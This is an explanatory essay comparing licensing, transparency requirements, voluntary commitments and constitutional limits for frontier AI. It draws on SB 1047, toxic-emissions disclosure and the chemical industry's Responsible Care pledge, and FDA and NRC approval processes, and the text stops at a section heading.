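# Transparency, voluntary trust-building and constitutional limits as alternatives to licensing powerful AI

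## What the four approaches are

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, promises and legal limits that apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these companies by their revenue and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The models write software and help with scientific research, but some of the same abilities could help an attacker break into computer networks or design a biological weapon. Governments have faced this mix of benefit and danger with chemical plants, drugs, nuclear reactors, biology and encryption software. Their responses fall into four broad approaches.

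Licensing, also called approval regulation, forbids an activity until a public authority approves it. A transparency requirement legally obliges people or organizations to give specified information to the public or a government body, but lets them proceed without approval. Voluntary trust-building means steps that a company or state takes without legal compulsion, such as declarations, visits or shared testing, so that others can check its conduct and come to rely on it. Constitutional restraint means court-enforced limits on what a regulator may do, set by a constitution or by a statute that copies its safeguards.

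Licensing, transparency requirements and trust-building all act on the developer. Constitutional restraint limits the regulator, so a country can combine it with any of the other three. People who fear what an agency might do with a licensing power can either refuse to create that power or create it under rules that a court will enforce.

### One release, handled four ways

Suppose a company called Larkfield finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in June. In Larkfield's own tests, the model breaks into corporate networks about as well as a professional.

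Under licensing, Larkfield sends its test results to an agency and waits for a decision. The agency compares the results with a standard, then approves the release, refuses it or attaches a condition, such as allowing only vetted security firms to use the hacking abilities. Releasing without a licence is an offence even if the model later proves harmless. The agency has stop power, the legal authority to block, suspend or withdraw a model. It could also step in well before June. Gregory Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, divided the work into three stages that a government could license separately: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, from *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (2024), Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A licence for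 deployment alone would come too late if a rival state had already stolen the model during training.

Under a transparency requirement, Larkfield publishes a summary of its test results and its safety framework, which sets out the dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It releases the model in June even if officials object to what they read. It might be fined for a false statement. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, uses "transparency" only for publication and "reporting requirements" where the information goes only to an agency. The difference matters to Larkfield because it could tell an agency exactly how the model gets into a network but could hardly publish those details. Neither duty makes the company wait for permission, so both count as transparency requirements in the wider sense.

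With trust-building alone, Larkfield invites an independent evaluator to test the model in April and promises to delay the release if the evaluator finds a serious problem. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests models or audits safety practices. Larkfield's promise is a voluntary commitment, and no court or agency can enforce the promise itself. If Larkfield releases the model anyway, it loses some credibility, and perhaps some customers and staff.

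Constitutional restraint applies when the regulator misbehaves. If the licensing agency turned Larkfield down in a letter that discussed at length the model's unflattering answers about the governing party, Larkfield could sue. In the United States, it could argue that the agency exceeded its statute, denied Larkfield a fair chance to reply, or imposed a prior restraint, which is a government order or licence requirement that stops expression before it occurs. Larkfield could also challenge a transparency law as compelled disclosure, which is speech that the government requires and that American courts review under the First Amendment. Winning either case would not establish whether the model was safe.

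### The reasons for each

The main argument for licensing is that some harms are irreversible. Smith contrasted licensing with liability, under which a court awards damages after the harm has happened, which is little use if the harm is an epidemic. But he conceded that knowledge of machine learning is mostly in industry and universities and that the federal government lacks it, so a licensing body would start out knowing less than the companies it judged. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report in favour of approval regulation for frontier AI, has a similar reservation. It recommends that governments take several steps before applying approval regulation to frontier models.

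Capture is the worry that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017. The agency administers more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he described how broadcast licences began as a way to secure diverse voices, competition and fairness, and how the industry then got those expectations weakened or removed. Licensed companies were protected from competition, which made them profitable, and they used the profits to gain political influence. Wheeler added that licensing suits AI less well than radio, because spectrum is scarce, whereas anyone can download and modify an open AI model, much as pirate stations broadcast from attics. That point is weaker if only the few most expensive models are dangerous,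 since individuals cannot build those at home, but it becomes stronger once a comparable open model appears.

The speed of technological change is an argument against detailed rules of any kind. Winter and Bullock cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, an American law on home taping that the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. They would have governments collect information now and regulate later if the information warrants it. They note that most of the significant AI safety legislation in force, including California's SB 53, already consists of transparency or reporting duties. They also think such duties impose very little burden. They estimate that a reporting rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to each send an official email every few months. That estimate leaves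 out the testing behind the emails.

Voluntary steps are faster still, because they need no legislature, and they draw on the people who understand the technology best. But a company can change its mind about its promises or lose control of its own governance. Smith opened his case for licensing with the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days Altman was back and five of the six board members were out. Smith took this as proof that self-regulation has limits.

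Constitutional limits exist to prevent abuse of power, and that reason applies to more than one kind of power. Winter and Bullock, who want agencies to have flexible authority, accept that unsupervised agency control over questions of great economic and political importance can raise constitutional problems. As a partial remedy, they propose granting agencies narrow authority, overseen by Congress and the White House. A company whose licence depends on the goodwill of the White House may find only the oversight by Congress reassuring, which is one reason to involve the courts as well.

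### The two errors of a gatekeeper

A licensing agency can err by approving a harmful model or by blocking a safe one. Let *p* be the probability that the model is harmful, *H* the damage if a harmful model is released, and *B* the benefit the public loses if a safe one is blocked. The expected loss is *p* × *H* from approval and (1 − *p*) × *B* from refusal, so refusal is better when *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *H*). If the damage and the benefit are equally large, the agency should refuse only when the model is more likely than not to be harmful. If the damage is 99 times the benefit, it should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 1%.

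The case for a gatekeeper therefore looks strong wherever *H* is a catastrophe, especially since an agency can later reverse a refusal but not a catastrophe. But Winter and Bullock doubt that the possible losses from AI are less bounded than the possible gains, because a powerful system might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. They give nuclear power as an example of the harm blocking can do. They hold that regulation kept it uncompetitive, and that hundreds of thousands of people have probably died early from air pollution that reactors would have avoided. Any such figure depends on how many reactors utilities would have built under lighter rules, which is very hard to know, but the example is a fair reminder that a refusal can also kill people.

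If an agency approves a harmful product, the victims can complain, but if it blocks a helpful one, most of the people who would have benefited never find out, so the agency has reason to lean towards refusal. Without a licensing rule, the developer makes the decision and can make the same two errors, but it collects the revenue from a release while bearing only part of the damage.

In practice, *p* is unknown. An agency that cannot tell a probability of 0.5% from one of 5% cannot apply a 1% threshold. This is probably the best argument for transparency, and it applies equally to people who expect to want licensing later and people who hope never to see it.

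### The American debate of 2023 and 2024

The debate in Washington started with licensing. On 16 May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should create "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", and that the agency should be able to revoke licences. In his slightly looser written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements" above a capability threshold. At the same hearing Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, suggested an agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The law firm Pillsbury summarised his idea as requiring developers to make a safety case (a reasoned argument that the system is safe enough) and to prove that the system's benefits outweigh its harms.

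In September 2023 two members of that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline of a law. The outline, which the AGORA database of AI policy documents lists as *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), called for an independent oversight body to license companies that develop advanced general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Congress did not enact it, and by 2025 the senators had turned to a bill for a federal evaluation programme, which Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) described as a step towards a permanent framework.

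California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have covered models that took more than 10^26 mathematical operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes its two main parts. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. They would also have owed a duty of reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). These requirements went well beyond disclosure, but they did not amount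 to a licence in the strict sense, since a developer could have released a model without waiting for official approval.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller and specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for where a system would operate or whether it would handle sensitive data or critical decisions. He remained open to regulation, writing that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and might have to act alone. Scott Wiener, the bill's main sponsor, responded that developers now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

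The complaint about size has held up fairly well. In the same month, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability by using extra computation when answering a question, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. Winter and Bullock point out that four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, R1, after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. Newsom's preference for regulating by use is more doubtful. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that rules on use can burden developers more than rules on models do, and they would rather regulate the few large frontier companies themselves.

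Dean Ball, then a policy analyst, had already looked for common ground with an opponent. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and the two men disagreed about SB 1047 before the veto and after it. They agreed, though, that nobody knew whether AI would matter about as much as word processing or would surpass human beings altogether, and that the people best placed to judge worked inside a few companies that published less and less. In Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) they proposed four measures, each of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

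- A developer tells the public when it first sees a major new capability, as its own safety plan defines one. It need not explain how it got there, and a government institute could pass on the news without naming the company.
- It publishes the document that sets out the goals and principles it trains the model to follow.
- It publishes its safety cases, with redactions where they touch on trade secrets.
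- Employees who report violations of the law or extreme risks get legal protection, with the text of SB 1047 as the starting point.

Marcus had wanted companies to have a safety case approved before they could proceed. Ball and Kokotajlo kept the safety case but removed the need for approval, so outside scientists would read and criticise it but could not stop the company. Their reasons were political as well as technical. They wrote that if a company built a system of world-changing power and only its staff and a few senior officials knew, the imbalance of power would be incompatible with republican government. The proposal appeals to both sides because the information is worth having whether the danger turns out to be large or small. Its two weaknesses are that the developer defines what triggers disclosure and that nobody in the scheme has authority to act if the disclosure is alarming.

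### Whether any of it can work

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Neel Guha, Christie Lawrence and nine co-authors, most of them at Stanford, examined four tools on offer while Congress was weighing the proposals of 2023: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They asked whether the technical means for each existed and whether the government had the capacity to use it, and they found problems with all four.

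A disclosure law may demand facts that a developer has no way of collecting, and an agency needs expert staff to check the disclosures. Registration, which lists a company without judging its quality, depends on criteria that may not reflect risk. Auditing lacks agreed measures, and auditors may depend on the companies that pay them. Licensing has the same problems as registration, and more. A general-purpose model has no single task to test, unlike a car, which can be crash-tested because engineers know what it is for. Developers also change their models often, so the agency must decide which updates require a new application. The FDA had already faced this problem with more than 500 medical devices that use AI. Tight control over updates prevents some harms but causes others by keeping hospitals from adapting a system to their own patients.

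These findings do not rank the four tools, and a government that took them as a reason to do nothing would still have the ignorance that made regulation hard. Guha and colleagues treated that ignorance as the central problem. They favoured adverse event reporting, which aviation and drug regulators already use, because it requires little of an agency's technical staff and lets the government learn which harms actually occur.

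The categories overlap. A duty to register becomes a disclosure law if the agency publishes what it receives, and an audit becomes a licence if officials must review it before a system is released. A regime's name is therefore a poor guide to its effect. It is more informative to ask what a developer, company or state must disclose and to whom, who can stop an activity and on what standard, what happens after a breach, and what limits the regulator.

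Under the Blumenthal–Hawley outline, developers would have given the oversight body information about their models and told users about training data, accuracy and safety. There would also have been a public database. The oversight body could have used its licensing power to stop a model. It would have judged companies on whether they maintained programmes for risk management, testing, data governance and incident reporting, but the outline set no level of safety that a model had to reach. The body could have taken enforcement action over breaches, and people harmed by a model could have sued. To limit the regulator and guard against capture, the senators proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, but they included nothing about deadlines, reasons for a refusal or a right of appeal.

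## Chemical plants: public emissions data and an industry pledge

In December 1984 toxic gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Another leak followed at the company's plant in Institute, West Virginia. Congress responded in 1986 with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act, which created the Toxics Release Inventory, a public record of the toxic chemicals that American factories release. The industry responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of conduct for members of its main trade association. This voluntary commitment and the Inventory's transparency requirement covered many of the same plants in the same years, so researchers could use the Inventory's data to check whether the pledge worked.

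### How the Inventory works

For most listed chemicals, a plant must report if it has at least ten full-time employees and, in a year, makes or processes 25,000 pounds of the chemical or uses 10,000 pounds in some other way. It reports how many pounds it released to air, water and land, and how many it sent elsewhere. The reports go to state officials and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which publishes them in a database with a map so that residents can look up nearby plants. According to E&E News' *EPA touts 21% drop in toxics emissions since 2013*, 21,752 facilities reported for 2022. They handled almost 32 billion pounds of waste and released 3.3 billion pounds of it. Most of the rest was treated, recycled or burned for energy.

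The Act gives nobody the power to stop a release, so a plant may release any amount that other laws allow, provided it reports the amount. Congress set the fine at up to $25,000 for each day of a violation, and inflation adjustments have since raised it. Residents can also sue a company that fails to file. The EPA needs evidence that a chemical harms people or the environment before adding it to the list, and companies can challenge the decision in court. Companies can also withhold a chemical's name if they can justify it as a trade secret. The most important gap is that the Act does not require plants to measure their releases. Engineers may estimate a release, for example by subtracting the solvent that leaves in the product from the solvent the plant bought.

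### Who reacted to the figures

Investors who learn that a company pollutes more than expected may sell its shares because they foresee lawsuits, clean-up costs or stricter rules. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, tested this on the first release of Toxics Release Inventory data, in June 1989. He calculated each company's abnormal return, which is the change in its share price minus the change predicted from the market's movement that day. Companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the first day, and journalists were more likely to write about those with higher figures. That loss is small for a large manufacturer, and it reflects only what investors had not already guessed, so a company already known to pollute heavily could report high figures without losing any market value. *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013)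 compared three highly polluting industries and found that the market reacted differently in each.

Neighbours can complain, organise or move away. Earlier research had found that the Inventory had no effect on households, but the economist Nicholas Sanders found that households revised their beliefs about local pollution when a 1998 change in the reporting rules produced more data. House prices fell after news coverage, though only within half a mile of plants that reported more than 100 tons. Lower house prices hurt homeowners first, and they put pressure on the company only if the neighbours then act.

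Managers and officials could also use the figures. Nobody had kept a record of toxic emissions before the Inventory, so many managers first saw an annual total when they had to report one. Some reductions probably saved money, because companies had paid for the solvent that escaped through their chimneys. Officials could see which chemicals and industries to regulate next.

### Did emissions really fall?

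Reported releases fell by about 40% between 1988 and 1999. King and Lenox calculated in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half between 1987 and 1996. The EPA gave much of the credit to the publication of emissions data and to the citizens' groups and journalists who used it. Manufacturers have contributed less to more recent reductions. EPA's *Toxic chemical releases have declined 21% in 10 years* (2024) reports that manufacturing releases fell by only 9% between 2013 and 2022, although the sector's value added rose by 14%. It also reports that electric utilities drove the 26% fall in air releases.

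It is hard to tell how much of this the Inventory caused, because large plants also had to comply with the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which grew stricter over the same years. Bui raised the question for oil refineries in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*; most people had assumed that disclosure was responsible. Studying only the chemicals that the other laws do not regulate would not isolate the effect of publication. *What we Know About What we Know About Toxic Polluter Behavior* points out that a refinery that changes its process to comply with those laws will also release different amounts of the unregulated chemicals. The natural comparison group would be plants that did not have to report, but there are no data for them.

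Some of the reported fall in emissions may also not have happened. De Marchi and Hamilton (2006), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, compared reported air emissions with the concentrations that EPA monitors recorded, and found that when plants reported large drops, the monitors did not always record similar ones. A mismatch does not prove that a plant lied, because a monitor also picks up chemicals from other sources.

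They therefore added a test based on Benford's law, which describes the first digits in many kinds of data that span several orders of magnitude. The share of numbers beginning with the digit *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up numbers tend to spread the first digits too evenly. The first digits in the plants' reports did not follow Benford's law for lead and nitric acid, which are heavily regulated.

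Some evidence supports the Inventory's figures. Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* that lead reports became more accurate, which they described as a puzzle. Figures across the Inventory as a whole follow Benford's law, which is evidence against widespread invention. But if every plant reported exactly half of its true emissions, the first digits would still follow the law, so the test would not detect the under-reporting. A report commissioned by the Sierra Club (2023), an environmental campaign group, questioned the accuracy of the public emissions data for 215 steel, coke, cement and aluminium plants.

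### The industry's pledge

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care, an industry code of conduct, in October 1989. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls also showed that people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so accidents at its rivals hurt a careful company's reputation too. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes across industries, observed that trade associations impose them only where the public sees an industry as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control.

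The association made Responsible Care a condition of membership for its roughly 180 companies. They had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but did not set performance targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how large a reduction, and King and Lenox noted that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member assessed its own progress every year and sent the result, signed by its chief executive, to the association. No outsider had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so, and one of its board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also restricted the penalties that competitors could impose on one another.

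The pledge could still have worked, because chief executives might be ashamed to lag behind their peers, and the better companies could teach the worse ones at the association's many meetings. But Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, described several ways such a scheme can go wrong. Dirty companies may join to improve their reputations. Members may sign and then do very little, and companies outside the scheme may benefit from any improvement in the industry's reputation without contributing to it.

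King and Lenox used the Inventory to find out which had happened. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996; 130 of the companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. To give more weight to more hazardous chemicals, they divided the pounds of each chemical by the smallest spill that must be reported as an accident. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so one pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. For each year and branch of the industry, they estimated what a plant of a given size would normally emit, and scored each plant by how far its emissions were above or below that figure.

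Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. After 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members. The industry as a whole improved faster once the program began, but the companies that sped up were mostly non-members, and members improved at about the same pace as before.

### The selection problem

Companies choose whether to join, so members and non-members may differ for reasons unrelated to the programme. Comparing them could understate the programme's effect if companies that find it hard to cut pollution join to protect their reputation, or overstate it if the companies that join were going to cut pollution anyway. The American Chemistry Council has advertised that companies in Responsible Care are four times safer than manufacturing as a whole. That gap could have been just as large without the programme, since chemical plants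 differ from sawmills, slaughterhouses and other factories in many other ways.

To address this, King and Lenox compared each company with itself over time, which removes constant differences between companies. The negative effect of membership was then no longer statistically significant. However, this method can estimate the effect only from companies that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that Responsible Care had made things worse, but more confident that it had not made members improve faster.

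*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) used instrumental variables, a method that relies on a factor that affects whether a company joins Responsible Care but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives an example. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, so a Dow plant in Louisiana may end up in the programme for reasons unrelated to Louisiana. Economists can then compare plants like that one with similar plants outside the programme. If Dow also copies the cleaner process to Louisiana, the comparison is biased, but the bias would tend to make members look cleaner than the programme made them.

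In the published article, which covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of progress. The earlier version, with a smaller sample, found no statistically significant average effect on pollution per employee. The evidence that membership brought no benefit is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did harm. Membership could still have done harm, because a company accused of negligence could cite it as proof that it followed accepted practice, and so feel less pressure to spend money on cleaner equipment.

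The programme may have done better on accidents. Members seem to have had fewer of them between 1988 and 2001, although estimates of the reduction range from 0.66 to 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method. This may be because an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people.

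### Adding outside auditors

When Lenox presented further research in 2002, an industry representative replied that the old codes no longer existed. The association had replaced them with a management system and a security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The old codes had also become much less necessary, because government rules by then covered 75% of the activities they required, up from 13% in 1988. From 2005 the association required independent auditors to certify every member's management system, and the first audits were due by the end of 2007.

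Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either. King and Lenox had expected something like certification to help. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they offer little support for the idea that auditors were what the pledge needed to work.

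The most likely reason is that auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting environmental goals and assessing its progress. The certificate did not require emissions to be below any particular level, so a company with modest goals and thorough paperwork could pass. The programme continues in this form, and the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety and Sustainability By The Numbers 2024* (2024) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities are under outside audit.

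### When disclosure is informative

The Inventory gave outsiders something to count in a common unit, pounds of a named chemical, unlike a promise to be careful, which AI companies have also made. Totals in pounds are still hard to interpret, because a plant can lower its total by replacing a large quantity of a mild chemical with a small quantity of a dangerous one. Weighting by toxicity helps, but experts disagree about the weights. King and Lenox checked their weights against a set that the EPA was developing and found a correlation of only 0.43.

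The figures also have to come from comparable firms. A large plant will usually emit more than a small one however well it is run, and the Inventory does not record how much each plant produces, so King and Lenox had to use employee numbers from a business directory instead. Plants do report the ratio of this year's output to last year's, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found it unreliable because a plant whose output had fallen by a fifth might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. If a disclosure law did not require any measure of size, the published figures would mostly reflect how big each company was.

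Readers of the data must also be able to act on it. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the chemical industry had become cleaner mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. Investors could sell their shares, residents could protest and legislators could tighten the law, all without the industry's consent. The self-assessments under Responsible Care went to an association whose board consisted of chemical executives and which had never used its only formal sanction.

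Finally, there has to be a way to detect false reports. Otherwise publication rewards dishonest companies, because they look better than those that report honestly. De Marchi and Hamilton compared the plants' own estimates with independent readings from the EPA's air monitors. Fines deter false reporting only to the extent that someone makes such comparisons. The Inventory would be more reliable if the law required plants to measure their largest releases.

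## Drugs and nuclear reactors: approval before use

Whereas a chemical plant may emit first and report afterwards, American law forbids anyone to sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, or to build a nuclear reactor until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does. People who want to license AI often have one of these agencies in mind. In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which companies would release AI models after proving them safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The order that followed was much weaker. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, describe a voluntary scheme that gives the government up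 to 30 days to review a model before release.

### Getting a drug approved

The FDA's control begins before the first human trial. Under the drug statute, section 355 of GovInfo's *Title 21*, a company must first send the agency its laboratory and animal results, manufacturing details and the trial design. The company may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA objects. The agency can halt a trial at any time with a "clinical hold", for instance if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the volunteers. It must explain the hold in writing and answer any request to lift it within 30 days. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity, usually in healthy people, and Phase II and III trials test safety and effectiveness in patients.

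The company then applies for approval by sending the FDA full reports of its studies, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. It must show by adequate tests that the drug is safe for the use on the label and provide "substantial evidence" that it works, meaning well-controlled studies by qualified experts. The FDA's regulations, in eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications* (2026), require such a study to have a valid comparison, such as a placebo group, and precautions against bias among patients, observers and analysts. The agency must refuse the application if it has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe. Uncertainty therefore counts against the company, and a federal appeals court confirmed in *Ubiotica Corporation v. Food and Drug Administration* that the applicant bears the burden of proof.

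For decades the FDA normally expected two trials showing that a drug worked. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of looking effective in one trial and about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing so in two. Since 1997 the law has also let the agency accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, such as animal data or results from similar drugs. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (2026), Prasad and Makary, then FDA leaders, announced that this exception would become the default. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) explains the draft guidance that followed in June. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, said that critics had thought the bar too low even under the old policy. Congress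 had not changed the standard, so a licensing agency evidently has a lot of room to decide what its statute requires.

The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. By statute, it then has 180 days to approve the drug or offer a hearing, unless the company agrees to more time. Reviews usually take longer because the FDA and the industry have negotiated targets under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the target is ten months after filing, or six if the drug has priority.

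FDA charges $4,600,753 for a drug application with clinical data in fiscal 2027, plus a yearly programme fee of $416,857, according to its *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments*. The trials cost far more. Estimates of the full cost of developing a drug, including failures, run from under $1 billion to more than $2 billion.

If the FDA is not satisfied, it sends a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies and, where possible, how the company could fix them. The company can then withdraw the application, demand a hearing, or fix the problems and resubmit, which starts a new review of two or six months. If it loses at the hearing, it has 60 days to go to a federal appeals court, which must accept the FDA's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them.

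The maker of a drug called Cothyrobal challenged the FDA in court twice. The FDA first refused the drug without a hearing, and in 1975 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, set aside the refusal and ordered a hearing. The FDA held the hearing and refused the drug again. The court upheld the second refusal in *Edison Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Food and Drug Administration*, in an opinion by Judge Tamm. Courts can order the FDA to hear an applicant, but they rarely overrule its scientific judgment.

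Selling an unapproved drug is a crime, and the government can seize the stock. The FDA can withdraw an approval after a hearing if new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or does not work. In an emergency, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can suspend sales before holding a hearing, but cannot delegate that power.

### Licensing a reactor

Like a drug company, a reactor applicant carries the burden of proof. It must satisfy the NRC that there is reasonable assurance of adequate protection for public health and safety. It does not have to prove that the reactor will be useful or cheap, whereas a drug company must prove that its drug works. The application covers the design, the site, possible accidents, security and emergency plans, and the public can read most of it.

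The NRC now offers three routes to a reactor licence. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes the two older ones, which the NRC wrote largely for big water-cooled reactors. Part 50 of its regulations requires a company to get a construction permit and later an operating licence, while Part 52 allows it to get both in one step. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) reports that the NRC added Part 53, an optional route for reactors of any technology, in March 2026, more than a year before Congress's deadline. Developers of reactors that aren't water-cooled no longer have to request exemptions from rules about water cooling.

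Neighbours, states and campaign groups can contest an application before a licensing board. Such hearings often took years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026). A rule the NRC published on 3 November 2026 sets firm schedules, and hearings will now begin before the staff finish their technical review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most hearings to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six.

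Those schedules do not apply when the NRC refuses a licence. The applicant can ask for a hearing, then appeal to the commissioners and finally to a federal appeals court, so the new deadlines limit delays caused by objectors but do little to speed up a company's own appeal. Many refusals are provisional. In January 2022 the NRC turned down Oklo, a developer of small reactors, because the company had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems, but Oklo was free to apply again.

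The NRC charges applicants for its staff's time, at a little over $300 an hour in fiscal 2025 and about half that for advanced reactors. Preparing the evidence costs much more. NuScale, which designs small reactors, says it spent more than $500 million and two million working hours on an application to certify one design. It applied at the end of 2016, and the NRC certified the design in early 2023. Nucleation Capital's *NRC Unveils Final Part 53*, an investor's account, cites a 2023 analysis that estimated a draft of Part 53 would save a single applicant $53.6 million to $68.2 million. Even if that estimate is right, the savings are a small part of what NuScale spent.

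Once a reactor is running, the NRC can fine its operator, order it to shut down or revoke the licence.

### Evidence on both kinds of error

Regulators sometimes approve products they should have refused. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

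Deadlines may make such mistakes more likely. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that FDA approvals bunched in the last two months before a review deadline. Drugs approved in those months were about five times as likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. The estimate was very imprecise because so few drugs are withdrawn, and FDA staff disputed some of the data. But Carpenter and other co-authors found the same pattern in 2012, using safety warnings as well as withdrawals. Hard cases probably take longer and so pile up near the deadline, which could explain part of the pattern. If haste itself does harm, the NRC could face the same problem, since a 2025 executive order told it to complete certain licensing actions within 18 months (Exchange Monitor, 2026).

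There is also evidence that delay does harm. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that companies introduced fewer than half as many new drugs after Congress began to require proof of effectiveness in 1962, and that consumers lost on balance. Some of the missing drugs would have been useless, so counting them overstates the loss. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster reviews under the 1992 Act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies submitted under it and later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. Their comparison leaves out harm from drugs that stayed on the market, but it is a serious argument that the FDA had been too slow.

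The evidence on reactors is harder to interpret. American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule*, from a think tank that welcomed Part 53, reports that only two reactors entered operation in nearly 40 years under the previous process. Both are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed them in 2012, but they did not start up until 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion, roughly twice the original estimate. Much of the overrun came from construction problems and the bankruptcy of the main contractor, Westinghouse. Cheap natural gas also discouraged other utilities from applying. A faster licence would not have fixed these problems, although safety requirements can raise construction costs too.

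### The agency that promoted what it licensed

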